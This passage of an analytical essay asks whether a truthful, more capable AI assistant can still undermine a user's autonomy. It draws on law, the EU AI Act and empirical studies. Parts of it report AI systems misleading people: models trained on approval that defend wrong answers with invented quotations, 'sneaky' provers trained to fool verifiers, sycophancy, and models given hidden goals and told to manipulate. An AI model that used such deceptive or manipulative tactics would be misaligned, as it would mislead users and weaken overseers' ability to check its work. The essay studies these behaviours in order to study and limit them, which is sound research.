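These cases support step 4 of the argument against the common view, because they treat the adviser's motives and the freedom of the person's decision as separate questions. *Etridge* is less helpful, because Lord Nicholls describes the presumption as an inference that the stronger party preferred his own interests, and Dana's assistant has no interests of its own to prefer.

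Independent advice is the usual way to show that someone decided freely, but the advice has to be adequate. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, a solicitor had checked that a woman understood a deed of gift and was signing it willingly. He hadn't found out that the gift covered almost everything she owned, or told her that a will would achieve the same thing better, so the gift failed. The court added that independent legal advice isn't the only way to rebut the presumption of undue influence. Lord Nicholls says that a person may understand a transaction perfectly and still be acting under someone else's influence.

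According to a summary of *Etridge* in Estates Gazette, the solicitor's normal duty is to try to make sure the client understands what she is agreeing to. The solicitor doesn't have to think the transaction wise: "Independent and competent advice does not mean independent and competent approval." That would be a reasonable standard for Dana's assistant too. It could make sure she understands the lease and then help her sign it.

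### Would the assistant have anything to explain?

Dana trusts the assistant with her finances, so by analogy her case meets the first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because leaving £60,000 in the bank is an ordinary thing to do. Handing the money to a friend is more likely to call for an explanation. A court that applied these principles would therefore look harder at the friend's sales pitch than at the assistant's warning.

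The case would be different if the assistant had persuaded her to move her savings into a fund its maker owned, or to give them all to a charity. The maker should then have to show that she had thought about it freely and knew how much she was giving up. Pointing out that everything the assistant said was true wouldn't be enough.

This approach has two limitations for AI. It deals with one transaction at a time, while an assistant may influence hundreds of decisions. A slight bias towards caution could add up over many of Dana's choices without any one of them looking odd to a judge. The law of undue influence also concerns gifts and contracts, so a court can return Pritler's £297,005 to his estate but can't undo a change in someone's beliefs.

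Her accountant could still give her the independent advice that the judges in these cases valued, if she tells him enough. If she asks him only whether the rent is normal for the area, he is in the same position as the solicitor in *Inche Noriah*, who gave advice without knowing how much was at stake.

### Digital asymmetry and the EU's rules

European consumer law has traditionally protected an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and careful, with extra protection for groups such as children. Natali Helberger and colleagues argued in 2021 that this standard doesn't fit digital markets, where a company designs the environment in which people choose and adjusts it as it learns from their behaviour. People can't do the same to the company. Helberger and colleagues call this "digital asymmetry" and argue that it leaves everyone potentially vulnerable, however clever or well informed.

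Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, take a similar view of AI systems that talk to users in a caring way and remember what they say. They argue that a list of vulnerable groups can never be complete, and that someone who isn't vulnerable in January may be by March, after a divorce or a lost job. They would instead look at the situation, including the topic, the person's state and the pattern forming across conversations. In one situation they describe, a person starts leaving her decisions to the system, or the system shapes them without her noticing. Dana, who is 52 and in good health, would appear on few lists of vulnerable people, but she may still be vulnerable when the subject is a commercial lease and an old friend is waiting for an answer.

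Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied a narrower test. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Under the European Commission's guidelines, lawful persuasion falls outside the ban if it is transparent and respects the person's autonomy.

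If Dana lived in France, her assistant would be unlikely to break this rule, because it says nothing false, uses no hidden techniques and is trying to prevent a loss. The ban is based on the assumption that we can tell persuasion from manipulation by the technique used, but the argument from capability asymmetry concerns cases where the technique is blameless.

The planned Digital Fairness Act may go further on the design of digital services. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on problems such as dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree to any proposal, so the act may not apply to AI assistants for years.

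### What people lose if AI stops persuading

If developers responded to the objection by having AI systems never try to change anyone's mind, people would lose some benefits. The best-known evidence of these benefits is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024).

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the AI for three rounds. In the first group, the researchers gave the AI each participant's reasons and instructed it to argue against the theory. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

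In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Both differences were about a fifth of the original belief. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers followed up with participants after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound.

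These figures predate a correction. *Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and they still report a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* also quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who says he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

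Other studies have found similar effects for conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*) and for antisemitic ones (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that short conversations also worked soon after the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, before much debunking evidence had accumulated.

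The persistence is striking because the effects in the UK policy experiments had mostly faded by the follow-up, though that follow-up came several months later. People may also find it easier to keep a correction about what happened than a new opinion on what the government should do.

### Why the conversations worked

If people changed their minds only because a machine told them to, they would lose some autonomy even if they benefited. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether this happens by removing one feature of the conversations at a time.

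| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the original. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects. In a second experiment, with a newer model, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8.

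The version without facts is the best test of whether people were deferring to the AI. The AI still told them that their theory was false, and it could use stories and sympathy. If they had been deferring to its verdict, this version should have worked nearly as well as the one with facts, but it didn't. People who trusted AI more did change their beliefs more, though even those with fairly low trust moved 10.7 points more than the control group.

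*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a human. Special reverence for machines therefore can't be the whole explanation, though people may still be deferring to someone who sounds like an expert.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, are more sceptical, because such experiments measure changes in belief without finding out what people think the AI is or how they judge its claims. In the transcripts of the 2024 study, they found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted. One told the AI, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues also worry that a failed attempt at persuasion may strengthen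 the person's belief.

Those who resisted were at least judging the persuader for themselves, though not always well. Those who changed their minds were responding to what looked like evidence, which is better than obeying a verdict but doesn't show that they could have spotted bad evidence. The same method can promote conspiracy theories, but Costello and colleagues found that the damage was reversible. After the researchers removed an AI's safeguards, it misled people, but a later conversation that exposed its false claims left them 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start.

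So some kinds of restraint give up more of the benefit than others. An AI can tell people what it is trying to do, keep its replies short and stop trying to persuade, and still provide most of the benefit. But this also means that a rule letting AI inform people without trying to persuade them would barely reduce its influence. Dana would hear much the same facts about the lease and find them just as hard to check.

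Developers could also leave the persuading to people. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) gave participants the same fact-checked arguments about immigration through GPT-4o, through people who could earn a bonus for persuading someone, or as text to read. All three methods moved participants towards the middle by about the same amount. If that holds for advice about restaurants, the assistant could give its facts to Dana's accountant. He might be just as convincing, and she could sue him if he got them wrong.

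### If the assistant says nothing

Even if the assistant keeps quiet, Dana's friend still influences her. Suppose that, in the ten-fact example, he has told her only the five favourable facts, so she thinks the chance of failure is 3%. If the assistant then gives her the five unfavourable ones, it corrects her estimate back to 50%. Those same five facts misled her when she had heard nothing else, so whether a selection of facts misleads her depends on what other people have already told her.

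The silence could cost her a lot of money. Suppose the restaurant has an 80% chance of failing, but her friend has convinced her that the chance is 20%. If she would get back £90,000 if it survives and nothing if it fails, she expects to gain £12,000 when she should expect to lose £42,000. She might accept that expected loss to help a friend, but she doesn't know she is facing it.

An adviser's silence can influence someone who relies on the adviser. If Dana asks the assistant to check her budget for the investment and it corrects the formulas without mentioning the lease, she may reasonably conclude that the lease is fine. A stranger in a café who overhears the friend's pitch and says nothing hasn't steered her, because she doesn't rely on the stranger. Lord Nicholls cites an earlier judge's description of some relationships of trust as carrying an "obligation of candour and protection",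 and an adviser with that obligation can breach it by keeping quiet.

A better objection is that Dana can judge her friend's influence more easily than the assistant's. She knows that he wants the money and that he was just as excited about the last scheme. Even if he is less honest than the assistant, he may threaten her autonomy less, because she knows how much to discount what he says.

That is a good reason for the assistant not to argue as hard as it can, but a weak one for it to say nothing. It can tell her what her friend left out, say how sure it is, and stop. The argument from silence justifies that much, but not another hour of persuasion if she has understood the facts and still wants to invest.

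An assistant's silence would harm some people far more than it would harm Dana, who has a solicitor and an accountant. Someone with £600 to lose and no money for professional advice may have no informed person to ask except the seller.

### What still separates the assistant from the solicitor

The comparison with human experts shows that a large gap in knowledge and argumentative skill doesn't by itself undermine autonomy. There is such a gap between Dana and her solicitor, but she remains in charge when he persuades her because other people can check him, hold him to his duties and hold him liable for his mistakes. This is consistent with step 4, where the claim is only that truthfulness and good intent aren't enough to protect autonomy.

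A legislature could provide some of the missing protections, none of which requires the adviser to be human. It could require an assistant's maker to put users' interests first, or hold the company liable for careless advice. The burden of proof could also shift to the company whenever an assistant talks someone into a drastic transaction.

The effect of having many separate advisers is harder to copy. If one solicitor is too cautious, his clients may learn that their friends' solicitors advise differently and start to question his advice. An AI assistant that is too cautious with millions of people will give them all the same advice, so comparing what they were told will only reassure them. The assistant also advises them on their health, children and politics, so a person who trusts it too much in one area may trust it too much in most of her life.

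The most important protection is an independent expert who understands the subject as well as the persuader does. Any other competent solicitor could read Dana's lease and tell her whether her own solicitor had made a mistake. For now, an experienced restaurateur could check most of what the assistant tells her. As the assistant's reasoning goes further beyond what such a person can follow, an independent human opinion will protect her less.

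## Can an AI be limited to persuading in ways the user can evaluate?

If outside experts can't follow the assistant's reasoning, its developers could restrict it to evaluable persuasion, which means using only arguments in which Dana could find any faulty premise or inference with the time and tools she has. Step 2 of the argument against the common view would then no longer apply to her, because she could assess the assistant's reasons no matter how much more it knew.

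### Planting errors to see whether people find them

Dana can understand an argument, such as the assistant's comparison with other restaurants, without being able to evaluate it. To test for this, researchers could take several hundred of the assistant's arguments about small businesses, alter one step in half of them to introduce an error, and ask people like Dana which arguments they accept. One altered argument might misread a break clause in a lease, and another might use closure figures from a much poorer town. The participants would have the same time and tools as Dana, perhaps an evening and a search engine.

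The researchers would also need to know how often people accept the unaltered arguments, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The results might look like this:

| Kind of argument | Sound ones accepted | Faulty ones accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums about rent and takings | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| Comparisons with other restaurants | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |

As with the reversal test, a ratio close to one means that being convinced gives Dana almost no information. Given these figures, the assistant could argue with her about the rent, but it couldn't use its comparisons to persuade her.

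The result would depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. If they planted only obvious ones, almost any argument would pass, so they would need errors like those the assistant makes, including the hardest to spot. They should also delete important facts from some arguments. People can't find an omission by rereading the argument, so this would test whether they know where else to look.

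### Sorting persuasion by how it works

Existing proposals mostly restrict the methods an AI may use. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which come from how the AI influenced her. Good reasons can lead to a bad outcome, as when someone is persuaded to cook a child a nutritious meal and doesn't know about the child's allergy. Outcomes are also hard to predict, because advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore concentrate on the process, and rank six mechanisms of persuasion by how likely they are to harm it:

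| Risk | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming expertise it lacks |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering |
| Intermediate | Seeming human | Simulating emotions |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery |
| Intermediate | Altering how choices appear | Cherry-picking facts |
| Lower | Personalisation | Mentioning a train's speed to someone in a hurry |

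Developers could then address the riskiest mechanisms first, for example by instructing a model to avoid them or training a second model to detect them.

The low rank for personalisation is debatable. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that if an AI influences everyone differently, people have no shared experience to complain about, so it is harder to hold anyone to account. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, mention limiting what an AI can know as one way to reduce the risk of manipulation. This might change little when the AI has only just met the user, since a few personal details barely made the models more persuasive in the experiments on political persuasion.

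In a note to one of their tables, El-Sayed and colleagues come closest to requiring that an AI persuade only in ways the user can evaluate. They say that an AI isn't persuading its listener rationally if it argues in technical terms she can't understand, and that its arguments then veer towards manipulation in disguise. That would stop the assistant from using legal jargon Dana can't follow, but it could still make a mistake in plain English that she had no way to catch.

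*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers now refer to manipulation or related concepts in the documents they publish about their models. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues found that company policies dealt mainly with harmful outcomes, such as content that encourages self-harm, and much less with how a model persuades.

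### What happened when a model stopped trying to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use a stricter definition of rational persuasion, under which an AI persuades someone rationally only if its evidence "withstands their rational scrutiny". They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, using the model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

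Each participant gave an opinion on a question such as how to split a sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of a small bonus.

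In the policy conversations, an AI judge checked replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% from the model without those instructions.

The extra manipulation often made no detectable difference to how many people the model persuaded. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and there was no significant difference between the two. On investments, both versions reversed more opinions than the cards, and the manipulative version outperformed the other only at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards. Manipulation seemed to matter more for health, where only the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards. But the cards in the health experiment were unusually persuasive, which makes it hard to compare health with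 the other subjects.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model used them. People were more likely to change their minds when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

The results for India also differed significantly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so developers shouldn't assume that a limit that works in one country will work in another.

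The experiments counted manipulative tactics and changes of mind, but did not check whether anyone had examined the evidence and found it sound. A person who changed her investment after talking to the less manipulative model may have examined its case carefully or hardly at all. Planting errors in the model's case and checking whether participants noticed them would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

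### Allowing only facts and arguments

The simplest limit would be to let the assistant use only facts and arguments. Results from Akbulut and colleagues suggest that developers could ban many manipulative tactics without making a model much less persuasive. That is a good reason to ban them, since they harm the way a person decides and often don't make the model more persuasive.

For the same reason, the ban would do little to close the gap between Dana and the assistant. Facts seem to account for much of AI's persuasive effect, and people in the UK policy experiments found inaccurate claims about as convincing as accurate ones. We have also assumed that Dana's assistant gives her only true statements and arguments, so it already complies with the ban.

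### Shorter and slower arguments

Developers could also limit the length and speed of the assistant's messages. In the UK policy experiments, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to match their speed and message length.

The main benefit for Dana would be more time to think about each claim. If the assistant makes 37 checkable claims in 14 minutes, she has about 23 seconds for each. If it makes 12, she has 70 seconds, which is enough to check a multiplication but not to find out whether a clause is normal in commercial leases.

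A strict limit on length would also force the assistant to leave more out. In the ten-fact example, an assistant that could mention only five facts could take Dana from 50% to 97% by choosing the unfavourable ones. She could check each fact more easily, but she would be no better at noticing what was missing. The assistant would do better to make one or two points and wait until she asks for more, so that she controls the pace.

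### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Slowing an argument down doesn't help if the reasoning is hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the reasoning easier to check, using school maths problems with known answers.

Researchers first trained a model only to get the answers right. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its working eventually became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

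Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier studies correct and incorrect solutions and learns to predict which are correct.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
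3. The researchers replace part of the verifier's training material with the prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones.
4. Both models start again from their original state, the verifier trains on the new mixture, and the game repeats for several rounds.

Ideally, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one, however convincing a sneaky prover makes it. Kirchner and colleagues call the first property completeness and the second soundness. In practice, a verifier can only approximate them. The planted-error test measures roughly the same properties in people, by how often they accept sound arguments and reject faulty ones.

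Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover got more problems right, and people got faster and more accurate at judging its solutions, even though the game had trained it to convince a small AI model rather than people. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as those of the original model, which got far fewer problems right.

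Checking the sneaky prover's solutions is close to a planted-error test, because an AI designed these wrong answers to look right. People caught a fairly high share of them, but that share fell in later rounds as the errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of their work came from a pilot study with design flaws. If the pattern is real, the same training that makes honest arguments easier to check also produces a model good at writing deceptive ones, and developers would have to control that model.

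The size of the gap mattered too. The game worked in much the same way when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues say their choice of settings may have caused this, but they also suspect that a checker can be too weak to verify anything. If so, this method may be unable to help a user like Dana once the gap is large enough.

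Training a model to write clearer solutions also makes it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that such a model got about 60% of problems right, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correct answers.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution, keeping the same answer, so that a weaker model can check it. On school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right on its own and the pair got 56.9%, while Kim and Lee's version of the older method got 22.3%. They didn't test whether people could check the translations, so the experiment shows that the loss of accuracy is avoidable, but not that users would benefit.

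A translator could give Dana a sound argument that isn't the basis for the assistant's prediction. In maths, a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer. But suppose the assistant predicts from a complicated pattern across thousands of businesses that the restaurant will fail, and then writes her a simple case about the rent. She could check that every step is sound and still not know why the assistant was so confident.

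It would also be harder to train a model this way on advice like Dana's than on school maths problems, which have answers that a computer can mark immediately. Developers could check forecasts against records of restaurants that opened years ago, but a correct forecast doesn't show that each step of the argument for it was sound. They also couldn't use any record to determine how much Dana should risk for a friend.

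### When people reward whatever convinces them

Developers usually rely instead on whether people like an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If people can't tell good arguments from bad ones, this may reward the model for sounding right.

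Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether that happens. Thirty-five experienced readers judged a model's answers to questions about long stories, with the story in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers compared models before and after training on stand-ins for human approval. For programs, the stand-in was passing two simple tests, because students usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

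| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with approval specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with approval from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen quotations, consistent reasoning and subtle mistakes about cause and effect. Their faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The students had spent slightly longer on these programs than on the ones the models wrote before training, so they hadn't simply been careless.

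Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious bugs that may explain much of the result. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but during training the model saw only the first 482, so it usually had too little information to answer honestly. The model that predicted approval didn't see the story at all.

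Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full story. This time, accuracy rose along with predicted approval. They didn't repeat the part with human judges. Wen and colleagues replied that shortening texts is common in training, and that withholding the story imitated the situation of real people, who can't check long articles in the time they have.

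The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it doesn't refute what Wen and colleagues found about the readers. Whatever made the models so convincing, capable readers who had the full text and a financial reason to be right still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the trained models. By the standard of the planted-error test, those readers could not evaluate the arguments in three minutes.

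Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products that learned from users. Training on approval can reward a model for agreeing with people, too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers that match their beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can push a model towards such agreement. An assistant trained this way might praise the restaurant because Dana likes it.

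Wen and colleagues found that models trained on the correct answers misled people much less often. Developers who want a model to persuade in ways users can evaluate should therefore reward it for being right and easy to check, not just for satisfying its users. This is harder when the correct answer isn't known, and hardest on questions like Dana's.

### Asking questions instead of making claims

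Koralus proposes that an AI should help people reason by asking questions, as Socrates did. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions on a topic but doesn't try to persuade her of the tutor's own view. The tutorial can succeed even if the student ends up disagreeing with the tutor.

The theory behind this is that people aim for judgments that would stay the same whichever relevant questions they considered, a state Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium". He argues that if a question moves someone closer to that state, the resulting change of mind is her own, whoever asked the question. He gives the example of a hungry person in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A delivery app asks whether she has seen what is most popular today, and she orders that because she is afraid of missing out. She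 wouldn't stand by that reason if she thought about it, so the app's question has made her choice less her own.

Dana's assistant might ask, "How will he pay the rent in February?" If she realises that her friend has never mentioned the winter, she has found the problem using things she already knew. She can also judge her own answer far better than she could judge a forecast based on thousands of other businesses.

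But questions can steer people too. Koralus warns that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", and says the AI must seek the truth itself to help someone else find it. He also accepts that a tutor's views guide which questions come up. If an assistant asked Dana ten questions about rent and none about loyal customers, that would be selective disclosure, and she might find it harder to notice because the assistant had never claimed anything.

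Koralus offers an argument but no experiment. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, in which models were less persuasive when they drew out people's views at length before arguing. That may not be a disadvantage for Dana if it means that people were keeping opinions they had good reason to hold.

An assistant's questions work best when the user knows enough to answer them. Dana can say what she would regret and whether her friend usually finishes what he starts. But if the assistant asks her whether clause 14 is unusual, she would have to ask the assistant for the answer.

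### Teaching people how AI persuades

The gap would also narrow if users became better at judging AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that earn higher rewards, and learn how models become persuasive or biased. About half of the 274 participants played the game, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

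People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (95% confidence interval: 4% to 65%). This figure combines all three situations, so it measures resistance to honest appeals as well as to attempted swindles. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether players had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

Becoming more resistant to all arguments could leave Dana worse off. Suppose she accepts 90% of sound arguments and 30% of faulty ones, and the game cuts her odds of accepting either kind by 42%. She would then accept about 84% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. If 950 of every 1,000 arguments from her assistant are sound, she would reject about 58 more sound arguments and only 5 more faulty ones. The same training would help her much more against a dishonest AI.

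Some evidence suggests the game did more than make people stubborn. Among those who gave money, players gave more to the charity on average than people who had watched the video, and less to the AI with no cause. Players also spent about a third longer talking to the hotel assistant. Fan and colleagues take the difference in payments as a sign that people were responding to the kind of request. But the payment comparison leaves out everyone who gave nothing, and the groups were small.

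Even a user who understood language models perfectly would know little about commercial leases. The training might teach Dana to ask where a figure came from, but she would need other knowledge to judge the answer.

### When the best reasons are the ones she can't check

All these limits raise the same dilemma, because Dana most needs the assistant's help with things she can't work out for herself, and she often can't check those things either.

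Suppose her £60,000 would become £90,000 if the restaurant survived and nothing if it failed, and that she would accept an average loss of up to £30,000 to help her friend. The reasons she can check, such as the rent and the winter takings, imply a 60% chance of failure and an average loss of £24,000, so she invests. The assistant also has a comparison with several hundred similar restaurants, which raises the chance of failure to 85% and the average loss to £46,500. An assistant limited to persuading in ways she can evaluate could not argue from that comparison, so she would invest even though she would refuse if she knew what the assistant knew.

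The limit would probably exclude more useful advice as AI improved. A better assistant might explain more of its reasons in ways Dana could check, but it would also find more patterns that nobody could explain to her in an evening. If developers relaxed the limit so that the assistant could use those patterns to persuade her, she would again have to rely on its honesty and competence.

A more workable rule would limit what the assistant argues, but not what it tells Dana. It could argue about the rent, where she would catch a mistake. It could then say once, "I also have a comparison that makes failure look much more likely. You can't check it, so here is how often my forecasts of this kind have been right." Dana would know that she was deferring to the assistant on that point, and could decide whether its record was good enough.

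Dana might also ignore the warning. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, an AI that could tell people they were wrong but couldn't give them facts or arguments had about a third as much effect on their beliefs as one that could. If Dana reacts the same way, the rule will protect her control over the decision, but sometimes she will lose her savings as a result. She would have less need to choose between checking and trusting if a second AI, for example, could check the comparison for her.

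## Can a second AI make up for what the user cannot judge?

If a second AI checks the assistant's comparison with other restaurants, Dana has two experts to judge. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of failure at 85% and the second AI puts it at 40%. She knows too little about restaurants to tell which is right, so she needs some other way to choose between them.

### Choosing between experts you can't check

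Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice decide which of two experts to believe:

- the arguments they give for their own view and against each other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- their credentials, or what people who know the field think of them;
- their interests and biases;
- how often they have been right before.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters can produce them without it. In AIs they are no sign of knowledge, because every chatbot replies this way.

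An AI's credentials are mostly test scores, which may not apply to an unusual lease in a small town. Its maker's interests are easier to investigate. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Dana can at least find out who made each AI and whether that company profits from her decision.

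Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but she can see whether one happens on the day an astronomer named, so she can recognise expertise she doesn't share. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can judge experts' reliability well enough. Goldman admits that a juror can't look up how often the expert witnesses have been right.

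AIs are easier to test than witnesses. Researchers could give both of Dana's AIs the same thousand restaurants from past years and compare their forecasts with what happened. They would have to choose restaurants whose outcomes weren't in the models' training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, found signs that models had been trained on the answers to some of its questions.

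### Why agreement between AIs counts for less

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own word. A second expert's agreement is further evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose Dana's assistant and another AI are each right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Out of 2,000 questions, the assistant gets 100 wrong. How much the other AI helps depends on how many of those mistakes it repeats:

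| | Independent errors | Other AI repeats 80% of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the other AI contradicts | 95 | 20 |
| Questions on which they disagree | 190 | 40 |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 99.7% | 95.9% |

When the AIs share most of their errors, agreement raises Dana's confidence by less than one point. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so disagreement is a useful warning in both columns, but similar AIs rarely disagree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's general principle that agreement adds nothing when experts aren't independent. These figures don't depend on that principle, since even the similar AI's agreement adds a little.

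Real models do share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

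Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Dana's accountant may know less about restaurants than either AI, but his mistakes are more likely to be different from theirs.

### How AI debate works

Dana could also have the AIs argue with each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do:

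1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards each AI for winning, so one can gain only at the other's expense.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, two AIs debate whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. The AI arguing for Alaska says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to understand the passport problem and its solution, but doesn't have to think of either.

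A debate can also reduce a claim that is too big to check to one small enough to check. Suppose the assistant tells Dana that exactly 312 of 400 similar restaurants closed within three years. An opposing AI that disputes this asks for the count in each half of the list and points to a half where the count is wrong. They split that half again, and after at most nine rounds they disagree about a single restaurant, which Dana can look up. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers. The method works because the total is made up of facts Dana can check one at a time, but she can't use it to settle whether those 400 restaurants were a fair comparison.

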